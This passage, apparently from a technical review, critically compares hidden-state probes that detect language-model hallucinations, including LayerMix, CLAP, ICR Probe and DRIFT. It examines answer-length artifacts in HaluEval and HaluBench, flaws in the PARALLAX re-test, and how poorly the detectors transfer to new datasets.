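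The last layer, probably the most common baseline in this field, does no better here than a randomly chosen layer, which also averages 0.918.

The best-layer probe has a small unfair advantage because Lee and colleagues chose its layer using the test scores, while LayerMix's layers were chosen using only training data. Lee and colleagues did not report a single-layer probe whose layer was chosen using only training data, so the fair gain from combining layers may be slightly above 0.002. It is unlikely to exceed 0.013, LayerMix's lead over the middle layer.

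Even a difference of 0.013 can matter in practice when scores are this high. Lee and colleagues calculate that it means 15% to 20% fewer false alarms for a detector set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

LayerMix's lead over the best layer is statistically significant in six of the nine combinations, so it is probably real. The lead also appears in a larger test of 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. LayerMix matched or beat the best layer in 72 of the 75 combinations of model and data set, but never by more than 0.008.

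The 0.034 gain from choosing a layer is larger than most of the leads reported for other detectors. CLAP's average lead over a last-layer probe was 0.013 in Suresh and colleagues' tests, and ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA was about 0.025 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. HD-NDEs led SAPLMA by 0.027 on question answering and by 0.14 on edited statements, the only one of these leads larger than 0.034.

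The comparison is rough because a better layer may help less on generated answers. It added only 0.014 in Suresh and colleagues' earlier study.

### Information spread over several layers

LayerMix trains each probe separately, so its small gain does not show that layers hold almost no information jointly. Suppose x and y in the two-entry example come from different layers. A probe on x scores 0.875, and a probe on y learns nothing. Averaging their outputs still gives 0.875, but a linear classifier trained on both layers at once scores 1.0.

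Lee and colleagues did test several detectors that process layers together. The table includes four of them:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 12 numbers describing how the hidden state's length changes with depth | 0.773 |
| Differences between neighbouring layers | 0.810 |
| Hidden states from three layers, joined end to end | 0.870 |
| All layers, treated as time steps by a small network | 0.890 |
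| Best single layer | 0.952 |

The last of the four was inspired by neural differential equations and comes closest to modeling depth in the way HD-NDEs might appear to.

The result for three layers makes it harder to trust these scores, which at face value are strong evidence against using the path across layers. The three-layer classifier's input includes the middle layer, which scores 0.941 alone. A well-trained linear classifier could give the other two layers small weights and do about as well, but this one scored 0.071 lower. Lee and colleagues used the same penalty as for one layer, which may not suit an input three times as long. The other detectors in the table may also have needed more tuning.

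In Suresh and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, joining all the layers of Llama-7B did slightly better than the last layer alone.

### Was the test fair to CLAP and ICR Probe?

Lee and colleagues ran CLAP's official code with three-fold cross-validation but used five-fold for the probes. CLAP therefore trained on two-thirds of the data instead of four-fifths, or about 17% fewer answers, which would probably matter most on the smaller data sets. CLAP scored 0.044 below the best layer on TruthfulQA, 0.019 below on FaithDial and 0.008 below on HaluEval, so the gap was smaller on larger data sets. A shortage of training data could explain this pattern, since CLAP has far more parameters than a linear probe, but the data sets also differ in other ways.

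The two groups may also have trained different versions of CLAP. Lee and colleagues describe a contrastive training objective, similar to LLM Factoscope's, while Suresh and colleagues describe an ordinary classification objective. Suresh and colleagues also searched for a good learning rate on each data set, which Lee and colleagues do not report doing for CLAP. Better training might therefore raise CLAP's score of 0.928, perhaps above the middle layer's 0.941, but CLAP would also have to beat the best layer to justify its extra parameters.

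ICR Probe's score of 0.578 is much weaker evidence. The method needs attention scores and the hidden states of the whole context, but Lee and colleagues extracted hidden states only at the last token. Their appendix describes a substitute that compares the lengths and directions of hidden states at neighbouring layers, without attention scores. This substitute scored 0.798 in one table, while the main comparison lists ICR Probe at 0.578. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference, and neither figure seems to come from the detector that Zhang and colleagues designed.

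Both detectors were also meant for generated answers, where the useful layers and the value of combining them could differ. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results do not cast doubt on the scores published for generated answers. In a small pilot, the mean shift from supplied answers failed to detect errors in generated ones.

The re-test did not include LayerMix on generated answers. The closest evidence comes from LOTUS, which did barely better with nine layers than with the best single layer.

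## A re-test that controls for clues in the benchmark text

Lee and colleagues gave every detector the same supplied answers. If the wrong answers in a benchmark tend to be longer than the right ones, all the detectors can use that clue, and comparing them on the same texts won't reveal it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much of the reported success comes from such clues by comparing each detector with a score that uses only the text of the answers.

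They tested 22 methods on six data sets, but only with Llama-3.3-70B. With eleven other models, ranging from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, they ran just four methods on two of the data sets. The 22 do not include LLM Factoscope, ICR Probe, CLAP, HD-NDEs or ACT-ViT. The main cross-layer detector in the comparison is their own, called DRIFT, which has nothing to do with Bhatnagar and colleagues' single-layer detector of that name. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B:

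| Data set | Items | Text only | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 500 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal (court cases) | 499 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 500 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,634 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | 500 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | none given | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the first four as tests where the model reads existing answers, and the last two as "live generation", where it writes its own. They conclude that clues in the benchmark text explain much of the field's apparent progress, and that only probes trained on labelled answers, such as SAPLMA and DRIFT, reliably beat chance.

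### Why HaluEval's wrong answers are longer

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions and right answers from HotpotQA, where the answer is often just a name. ChatGPT then wrote a wrong answer to each question, with instructions that allowed it to be about five words longer than the right one. If the right answer is a single word, such as "Conservative", the wrong one can be six times as long.

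TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises against using HaluEval. On HaluEval's question-answering part, a rule that flags every answer longer than 27 characters is right 93.3% of the time. A separate audit, *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on the answer text and reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval, mostly because of answer length. The classifier scored 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.821 on MedHallu.

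Careful selection can remove such clues. After the same audit dropped the TruthfulQA pairs with the strongest clues, leaving 476 of 790, its classifier scored close to chance. TruthfulQA's creators have since released a two-choice version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, in which the wrong answer resembles the right one in format and length where possible.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' own wrong answers, not just supplied ones, tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate detectors. In 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. A detector that uses length may therefore have some practical value, but it will miss short, confident mistakes.

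### The printed formula gives both answers the same score

The text-only score in *PARALLAX* uses *TF-IDF*, which turns a text into a list of word counts and gives rare words more weight. The score is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the texts share no words:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

This formula compares the right and wrong answers to a question. It doesn't include the response that the detector is supposed to judge, so both answers get the same score. One HaluEval example has "U.S. Highway 60" as the right answer and "U.S. Highway 70" as the wrong one. They share two of their three words, so without the extra weight for rare words their similarity is 2/3. For "Conservative" and "Labour Party" it is 0.

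Across a data set of such pairs, the hallucinated answers have the same list of scores as the correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Picking one answer per question at random would also give about 0.5. The formula as printed can't produce 0.98, so the code must compute something else.

The published AUROCs look more like those of a classifier trained on the wording than a measure of similarity between the response and the reference answer. With a similarity measure, a correct answer would match itself perfectly, and the AUROC would be close to 1 on every paired data set, but it is 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The published values are within 0.03 of the separate audit's on HaluEval and TruthfulQA, though 0.11 lower on MedHallu. The conclusion that HaluEval's labels can be predicted from wording therefore holds, even though the similarity formula can't be what established it.

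### An answer key in the prompt is a different problem

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also write that the four data sets put the correct answer into the prompt. Their diagram shows a prompt that contains both answers, one marked as correct and the other as hallucinated. A model given this prompt can compare the response with the marked answers. HaluEval's own test instead picks the right or the wrong answer at random and shows only that one.

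Any earlier study that used HaluEval's supplied answers has the clue from length, but only studies with a similar prompt include an answer key. Either problem could produce a high score for DRIFT in *PARALLAX*.

To remove both, Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This drop is the most direct evidence in *PARALLAX* that supplied answers inflate scores, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain how they labelled the new answers, and poor labels would lower the score too. *CHORD* (2026) uses HaluEval in a similar way and hides the false answer from the model, so the benchmark can serve as a generated-answer test.

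### Near-chance scores from methods that should work

SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is hard to believe, because it means a trained probe barely beat guessing on data where a length rule is right 93% of the time. Li, Geng and colleagues' version of SAPLMA scored 0.895 on HaluEval with Alpaca-13B.

The same doubt applies to another baseline, ACT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe both ACT and a reduced version of DRIFT as logistic regression on concatenated hidden states, yet ACT scored 0.49 on TruthfulQA and the reduced version scored 0.74. They attribute the near-chance scores of ACT and several other baselines to the methods themselves, but in some cases mistakes in running the methods are at least as likely an explanation.

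Some of DRIFT's own reported scores also conflict. On HaluBench, it scores 0.915 in the main results but 0.804 in another table, although it was trained and tested on HaluBench in both cases. On MedHallu, it scores 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

Comparing a detector with the text-only score also doesn't establish where the detector's signal comes from. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspect a clue in the text whenever a method's AUROC is less than 0.05 above the text-only score. (By this rule DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is suspect, but they list it as the best clean result.) Two detectors can both score 0.75 but make mistakes on entirely different answers, so similar scores don't show that they use the same signal. A detector can also beat a simple text score just by making better use of the wording. It would be more informative to combine the text score with the detector and measure what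 the hidden states add, or to test on pairs with matched wording.

### DRIFT: differences between four upper layers

DRIFT reads hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, which in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B means layers 48, 56, 64 and 68. It has four steps:

1. Average the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each of the four layers.
2. Form all six pairs of layers and subtract the earlier average from the later one.
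3. Add two numbers for each pair, the cosine similarity of the two averages and the distance between them.
4. Pass everything to logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

Each hidden state in this model has 8,192 entries, so the classifier receives

6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers

Only three of the six differences between layers are independent, because the other three are sums of them. For example, if one entry has the values 2, 5, 6 and 10 at the four layers, the changes between neighbouring layers are 3, 1 and 4. The other differences are 3 + 1 = 4, 1 + 4 = 5 and 3 + 1 + 4 = 8.

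As with LOTUS, the differences omit the starting state, and a linear classifier on the joined hidden states can reproduce any weighting of the differences. The only features it cannot reproduce are the cosines and distances, 12 numbers in all. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this directly with the reduced version, DRIFT-concat, which joins the averaged states without subtracting anything. One passage in *PARALLAX* lists only three layers for DRIFT-concat, leaving out the one at 85%, so it may have had slightly less information than DRIFT.

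The table shows average AUROC over all 12 models:

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | 0.706 | 0.878 |

On TruthfulQA, DRIFT-concat beat DRIFT with all 12 models. On HaluBench, it did better with eight, the same with one and worse with three. Taking differences never helped on TruthfulQA and had almost no effect on HaluBench.

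The penalty may have contributed to this. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write in one place that they chose C from four values by cross-validation, and in another that they used C = 1.0, the default that lowered the scores of Lee and colleagues' probes by up to 0.03. The training sets had only about 1,300 answers for TruthfulQA and 400 for HaluBench, so a weak penalty could hurt DRIFT most, since it has the longest input.

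### Four layers against one

With Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scored 0.915 on HaluBench and SAPLMA scored 0.911. Each score has a standard error of at least 0.013 with 500 answers, so the difference of 0.004 is far too small to be meaningful. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA led by 0.022 and beat DRIFT with 11 of the 12 models.

This is a better baseline than most earlier studies used. In the fullest description, SAPLMA is logistic regression on the last token, with the layer chosen by cross-validation. That makes it a best-layer probe whose layer doesn't depend on the test answers. (Elsewhere *PARALLAX* describes it as a probe on the last layer.)

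DRIFT-concat led SAPLMA by 0.012 on TruthfulQA, but the entire lead comes from two of the twelve models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. On the other ten, SAPLMA was ahead by an average of 0.004, so the overall lead is weak evidence that joining several layers helps. The result for Qwen3-32B is also unusual, because DRIFT-concat scored 0.817 and DRIFT only 0.671. The 4-bit version of this model had produced invalid numbers on TruthfulQA, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu extracted the hidden states again at 8 bits.

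On Llama-3.3-70B, the best single-layer version of DRIFT scored 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.898 on HaluBench. Using all four layers raised the scores to 0.729 and 0.915. SAPLMA, which uses one layer, beat four-layer DRIFT on TruthfulQA with 0.751, perhaps because it reads the last token instead of an average over the answer. On TruthfulQA, the choice of token seems to matter at least as much as the number of layers.

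The extra layers also make detection slower. Once the hidden states had been computed, DRIFT took about 1.2 seconds per answer and SAPLMA took 0.11 seconds. Both needed only about 250 labelled answers to get close to their best scores on TruthfulQA.

### HaluBench contains HaluEval

Hussain and Kantarcioglu rely on HaluBench as evidence of a genuine internal signal because, they say, the model writes the answers freely. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) describe building the benchmark differently in *Lynx*. For four of its six parts, they took correct answers from existing data sets and had GPT-4o alter some of them slightly to make them wrong. RAGTruth supplied 900 items. The largest part, about 10,000 of some 15,000 items, is HaluEval's question-answering data.

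None of the 12 models wrote these answers for the benchmark, so this is a supplied-answer test. Answer length also remains a clue to whether an answer is hallucinated. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* maps the answers by meaning, without using the question or the passage, and shows hallucinated and faithful answers in separate clusters, but only in the HaluEval part.

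A rough calculation shows how far this clue could go. Suppose that the sample of 500 has the same mix as the full benchmark, with both labels equally common in each part. Imagine a detector that sorts the HaluEval answers perfectly by length and gives all the others the same middling score. Two-thirds of the items are from HaluEval, so in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of all pairs neither answer is, and the detector can only guess. It orders the remaining 8/9 correctly. Its AUROC is

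8/9 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 0.94

That is higher than DRIFT's 0.915 and SAPLMA's 0.911, even though the detector has no information about a third of the benchmark. Real length clues are imperfect, so the true figure would be lower, but a score of 0.91 here does not prove that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

Two details in *PARALLAX* make this explanation more plausible. The text-only score is 0.77 on HaluBench, but the diagram shows about 0.50 for both "live" data sets. The best single detector on HaluBench also performed about as well with 20 training answers as with the full training set, as one would expect if it relied on something as coarse as length. Reporting the HaluEval items separately would show how much of the score depends on them.

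### RAGTruth and the limits of a null result

RAGTruth tests whether a model's answers are supported by the documents it was given. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models answer questions, summarise news and describe businesses, and paid people to mark every unsupported passage. The errors arose naturally, so they are more realistic than HaluEval's. But none of the six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) is among the 12 in *PARALLAX*.

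If Llama-3.3-70B read these responses, the test used supplied answers here too. If it wrote new ones, the expert labels would not apply to them, and every detector would score near chance for that reason alone. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's description suggests that the model wrote new responses, but their use of the expert labels suggests that it read the existing ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none was significantly better than chance. But their table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is correct, that method scored far higher than the others, which they don't comment on.

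A result near 0.5 also means little if the test set is small. They describe holding out 20% of each data set, which for RAGTruth would be 100 responses, about 31 with one label and 69 with the other. Near chance, the standard error of the AUROC is then

√((31 + 69 + 1) / (12 × 31 × 69)) ≈ 0.06

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

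The test may have been larger, though. The published 95% interval for DRIFT on HaluBench runs from 0.889 to 0.938, which is about the width expected from 500 answers and less than half the width expected from 100. Perhaps every answer was scored by cross-validation. In that case, the standard error on RAGTruth is about 0.03, and the test would almost always detect a true AUROC of 0.60. The null result for DRIFT and SAPLMA would then be fairly solid for this sample and amount of training data.

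It would still be surprising, because RAGTruth contains clues of its own. The two OpenAI models hallucinated in 14% of their responses and the other four models in 58%. A detector that detected only whether an OpenAI model had written the response would reach an AUROC of 0.70 on the whole collection, and nearly as much on the question-answering part alone. If the sample included responses from all six models, a trained probe should have picked up some of this difference. If it did not, that would point to mismatched labels or another fault in the experiment. This clue would be absent if all 500 responses came from one model, but *PARALLAX* does not identify which models wrote them.

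Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained on only about 400 responses, whereas the full collection has 15,090 for training, according to *LUMINA* (2025). Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B itself on the full training data, and it detected hallucinations about as well as methods that prompt GPT-4. A model can evidently learn to detect hallucinations in these texts, so it is too early to conclude that hidden states carry almost no signal about them.

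### Which earlier results rest on these data sets

The clue from wording matters for earlier cross-layer results only where the detector read the benchmark's own answers:

| Detector | Data set | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | HaluEval | The benchmark |
| HD-NDEs | HaluEval, TruthfulQA | The benchmark |
| MultiHaluDet | HaluEval | The benchmark |
| LayerMix | HaluEval (dialogue), TruthfulQA | The benchmark |
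| ICR Probe | HaluEval | Almost certainly the tested model |
| LOTUS | TruthfulQA | The tested model |

For the first four, scores above 0.9 on these data sets are weak evidence that the detector recognises falsehood. MultiHaluDet's 0.98 on HaluEval matches the text-only result, though the two come from different samples. This problem does not affect HD-NDEs' large lead on edited statements, because those statements come from another source and differ by only a word or two.

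The clue could also distort comparisons between detectors. A detector that reads every token, such as HD-NDEs, has more direct access to an answer's length than a probe on the last token, so length could account for part of its small lead on question answering. In Lee and colleagues' re-test, all the main probes read the same token. The greater risk there is that an easy clue, detectable at almost every layer, raised all the scores close to the maximum and left little room for a cross-layer detector to do better. On HaluEval's dialogues, the best single layer scored 0.961 and LayerMix scored 0.962.

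The CLAP and ACT-ViT experiments don't use HaluEval or TruthfulQA, and the tested models generated the answers. Their small gains over single-layer probes are therefore better evidence on this point than larger gains on supplied answers. But the wording of a question can also reveal whether the model is likely to get it wrong, as *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues, and using generated answers doesn't remove that clue. Sharma and colleagues ruled it out by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Of the cross-layer detectors above, only LOTUS and ACT-ViT have results from such a test.

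## Do the detectors work on datasets they were not trained on?

Testing a detector on a new dataset can reveal whether it learned anything more general than clues in the wording of its training benchmark, because those clues are useless on data that lack them. Such a test is also closer to real use, because nobody can collect labelled answers in advance for everything users will ask.

The difficulty depends on how far the new data are from the training data. A detector may meet a new type of fact in a familiar sentence format, a new set of questions, or a different task altogether. The table lists the main results for detectors from the earlier sections. The scores are AUROCs, except for LLM Factoscope, which has accuracies:

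| Detector | What changes | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Factoscope, six models | Type of fact | 0.975 | 0.833 |
| HD-NDEs, controlled equation, Vicuna-13B | Topic of the statements | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| ICR Probe, Qwen2.5 | Question-answering data set | 0.777 | 0.714 |
| ICR Probe, Llama-3 | Question-answering data set | 0.764 | 0.685 |
| CLAP, Llama-7B | From TriviaQA to questions about cities | 0.820 | 0.574 |
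| CLAP, Llama-7B | From Natural Questions to questions about cities | 0.866 | 0.558 |

The rows come from different models and labelling rules, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. But the results vary widely, from a detector whose score drops by 0.01 to one that is barely better than guessing.

### A new type of fact

For *LLM Factoscope*, He and colleagues removed one relation from the training data, trained the detector on the rest and tested it on the missing relation. They did this with three relations: books and their authors, celebrities and their countries, and athletes and their countries. The table shows average accuracy over the six language models:

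| Detector | Familiar relations | Missing relation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Factoscope | 97.5% | 83.3% |
| Single-layer activations | 84.7% | 72.7% |
| SAPLMA | 84.4% | 75.0% |

(The published average for SAPLMA on Vicuna-7B is lower than its three scores imply, so the last figure here comes from the individual scores.)

Factoscope remained the most accurate, but its accuracy also fell the most, by 14 points compared with 9 for SAPLMA. Its error rate rose from 2.5% to 16.7%. Accuracy ranged from 97.9% on athletes with GPT2-XL to 63.5% on celebrities with StableLM. Factoscope beat SAPLMA in 11 of the 18 combinations of relation and model, but did worse than SAPLMA in all three that used StableLM.

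Some of the drop may occur because the three relations left out of training are harder, not because the detectors transfer poorly. The average for familiar relations covers every relation in the data, so the two scores could differ in difficulty.

The test data also resembles the training data. When the celebrities' countries were left out of training, the athletes' countries were still included, so the detector had seen plenty of answers that named a country. The labelling rule also counts a continuation such as "a beautiful city" as an error for every relation, so a detector that has learned to flag vague continuations can also flag them for a relation it wasn't trained on.

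He and colleagues expect the activation map to depend on the subject matter, but the word ranks and probabilities to work for any type of fact. This is plausible, since an early rise to rank 1 is the same pattern whether the word names an author or a country. On GPT2-XL, accuracy on relations missing from the training data improved as they added these measurements to the activation map. They did not test the ranks and probabilities without the map, so it is unclear how well these would transfer alone. They advise training the detector on data similar to the data it will be used on.

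With StableLM, the baseline classifier on single-layer activations was only 33.3% accurate on the book-author relation. The classes were balanced, so random guessing would have given 50%, and reversing every prediction would have given 66.7%. A pattern that separates right from wrong answers on the training relations can evidently be reversed on a new one.

### A new topic in the same format

Li, Geng and colleagues trained their detectors on edited statements about companies, scientific facts and cities, and tested them on statements about inventions. They used one language model, Vicuna-13B:

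| Detector | Trained on inventions | Trained on the other topics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.693 | 0.654 | −0.039 |
| MIND | 0.712 | 0.676 | −0.036 |
| Probe@Exact | 0.702 | 0.694 | −0.008 |
| Neural ODE | 0.804 | 0.796 | −0.008 |
| Neural CDE | 0.812 | 0.801 | −0.011 |
| Neural SDE | 0.859 | 0.843 | −0.016 |

The differential-equation detectors dropped less in score than SAPLMA and MIND, but so did Probe@Exact, which reads a single token and uses no differential equation. Even if all 500 statements about inventions were in the test set, each score would have a standard error of about 0.02, so most of these changes could be noise.

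The detectors also had more training data in the transfer test. The other three topics contain 1,610 statements, whereas three-quarters of the inventions statements would be 375. The extra examples could have made up for part of the drop in performance caused by the new topic.

GPT-4o edited the statements on all four topics in the same way. If the detectors partly learned to spot negations such as "doesn't", that clue would work as well on inventions as on companies. The small losses are therefore equally consistent with the detectors having learned to recognize falsehoods or GPT-4o's edits.

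### ICR Probe on other question-answering data

Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on each of their four data sets and tested them on the other three. On Gemma-2, ICR Probe's AUROC fell by 8.61% on average, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for a semantic entropy probe.

With this model, ICR Probe's AUROC was 0.044 higher than SAPLMA's on familiar data. On new data, after the drops, its lead was between 0.05 and 0.06, depending on whether the percentages are relative or in AUROC points. Most of that lead was therefore already present on familiar data.

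For Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, they report transfer scores for ICR Probe only. The table compares the detector trained on each test set's own training data with the average of the three detectors trained on the other data sets:

| Tested on | Qwen2.5, own data | Qwen2.5, other data | Llama-3, own data | Llama-3, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| SQuAD | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.763 | 0.690 |
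| HotpotQA | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.733 | 0.596 |

HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, so the questions hardly change when a detector is trained on one and tested on the other, and the samples may even share some. With Llama-3, the detector trained on HotpotQA scored 0.778 on HaluEval, while the one trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.760. Excluding this pair, in both directions, raises the average drop in score from 0.062 to about 0.07 on Qwen2.5 and from 0.078 to about 0.09 on Llama-3.

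For both models, detectors trained on other datasets score lowest on TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues write that all the scores exceed 0.6, but with Llama-3 the detectors trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA scored only 0.566 and 0.593 on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that Zhang's team used TriviaQA without supporting passages, while SQuAD and HotpotQA questions are normally answered from a passage. A model may go wrong in different layers when it recalls a fact than when it copies one from a text.

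These results count against the ICR Probe paper's explanation that the detector transfers because it captures dynamics "independent of dataset-specific artifacts". If it did, the choice of training data would hardly matter. But on TriviaQA with Llama-3, detectors trained on other datasets kept only about 41% of the margin over guessing that a detector trained on TriviaQA achieved.

The explanation may still be partly right. ICR Probe avoids one problem, because an ICR score is computed the same way for any text, whereas a probe on hidden states depends on a particular direction among thousands of coordinates. But ICR Probe's classifier must still learn which layers have unusual scores when an answer is wrong, and those layers seem to differ between datasets.

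### CLAP against a well-chosen layer

The transfer test for CLAP is the most useful one for judging whether extra layers help, because it includes the best-layer probe, which was missing from the main comparison. Suresh and colleagues used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The Wikidata questions were about which countries cities are in, players' birth dates and film casts. Training on one of these five datasets and testing on another gives 20 pairs.

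They also trained a separate linear probe on every layer and tried four ways of using them:

- take the last layer's probe;
- take the probe that was most accurate on validation data from the training set;
- for each answer, take whichever probe is most confident;
- let all the probes vote.

The table shows CLAP's gain in AUROC over each method, as a percentage of that method's score:

| Model | Last layer | Most accurate layer | Most confident layer | Vote |
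|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |
| Average | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

On average, CLAP outperforms a probe on the last layer by 3.9%, but outperforms a probe on the most accurate layer by only 1.4%. If the probe on the most accurate layer had an AUROC of 0.65, a 1.4% lead would be about 0.009. With Llama-3.1-8B, the newest model in the test, that single-layer probe did better than CLAP.

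Picking the most confident probe for each answer came closest to CLAP. Like CLAP's attention, this method uses every layer and can rely on different layers for different answers, but it needs only a set of linear probes. It beat CLAP with two of the five models.

Suresh and colleagues report much larger gains over semantic entropy probes, between 15% and 45%. The largest gain, 45.2% with Llama-7B, is hard to interpret. If CLAP's average AUROC with that model was below 0.726, the entropy probe scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Kossen and colleagues found that entropy probes transfer better than probes trained on correctness, so this baseline may well be faulty.

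Percentages also hide how low the scores can be. For Llama-7B, Suresh and colleagues give the actual AUROCs on the questions about cities:

| Detector | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling over layers | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| Concatenation, full hidden states | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 0.544 | 0.528 |
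| CLAP, two encoder layers | 0.574 | 0.558 |

They conclude that attention clearly helps here. The larger version of CLAP beat concatenation with about the same number of parameters by 0.006 and 0.014, but its own scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.010 and 0.026. The smaller version did worse than concatenation both times. None of these detectors would be much use in practice. CLAP kept 23% of its margin over guessing after training on TriviaQA and 16% after training on Natural Questions.

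### A single-layer detector that transfers well

DRIFT, a detector that reads one layer, has better transfer scores. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained it on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. They fixed the layer at 19 because choosing it on the target data would have spoiled the test.

Most of DRIFT's transfer scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 when it read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. ICR Probe's transfer scores with the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The comparison is loose, since only TriviaQA appears in both studies and DRIFT was trained on far more answers, but it shows that good transfer doesn't require many layers.

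The data sets in this test are quite similar. Three of the four consist of short factual questions, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers with the same prompt. DRIFT also gets good results from the question alone, which suggests how it transfers. Without the answer, it can only estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, for example from how obscure the subject is, and obscure subjects are hard in any collection of trivia. This signal is useful, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Bhatnagar and colleagues ran no other detector in this test, so a linear probe on layer 19 might have transferred equally well.

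Translated data, such as that for MultiHaluDet, tests another kind of transfer, to a different language. A high score on it is weak evidence that the detector would work on new questions, because translation doesn't change the questions or where the wrong answers came from. For example, if wrong answers are longer than right ones in English, they probably still are after translation.

### RAGTruth, where the task gives the label away

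Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They worked mainly with RAGTruth, whose three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses.

They did not test any of the cross-layer detectors above. The main detector in their study was ReDeEP, which combines measures of how much attention the model pays to the supplied documents and how strongly its feed-forward blocks change the hidden state. They compared it with SAPLMA, linear probes, random forests and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features.

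Dubanowska and colleagues first found a simple clue. Models make many more errors when describing businesses than in the other two tasks. In the test responses from Llama-2-7B, the published figures imply that 82% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. Consider a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. If the three tasks are equally common, the rule catches

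0.82 / (0.82 + 0.347 + 0.34) = 54.4%

of the hallucinated responses, and a similar calculation shows that it passes 87.9% of the correct ones. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, or 0.712. This is the score that Dubanowska and colleagues report for the rule, and it is close to ReDeEP's 0.732.

A detector can easily find this clue in the hidden states. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, which is full of brackets and field names. A linear probe on the last layer recognised that task with an AUROC of 1.0.

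Looking at each task separately removes the clue:

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the task | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Every detector did better on the combined data than on any single task. The linear probe scored highest throughout, though Dubanowska and colleagues report the score from its best layer, which gives it a small advantage if they chose that layer using the test responses. The results were less consistent with Llama-3-8B. The linear probe scored 0.875 on questions but 0.500 on business descriptions, where ReDeEP scored 0.508.

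Next, they trained detectors on all of RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where Llama-3-70B judged the models' answers against the references. With Llama-2-7B, the linear probe scored 0.514, the random forest 0.503, SAPLMA 0.552 and ReDeEP 0.516. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.686. Training only on RAGTruth's questions didn't help either, although both data sets involve answering from a passage. The linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth.

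They conclude that all the methods are close to random outside their training data. There are several reasons to read this more cautiously.

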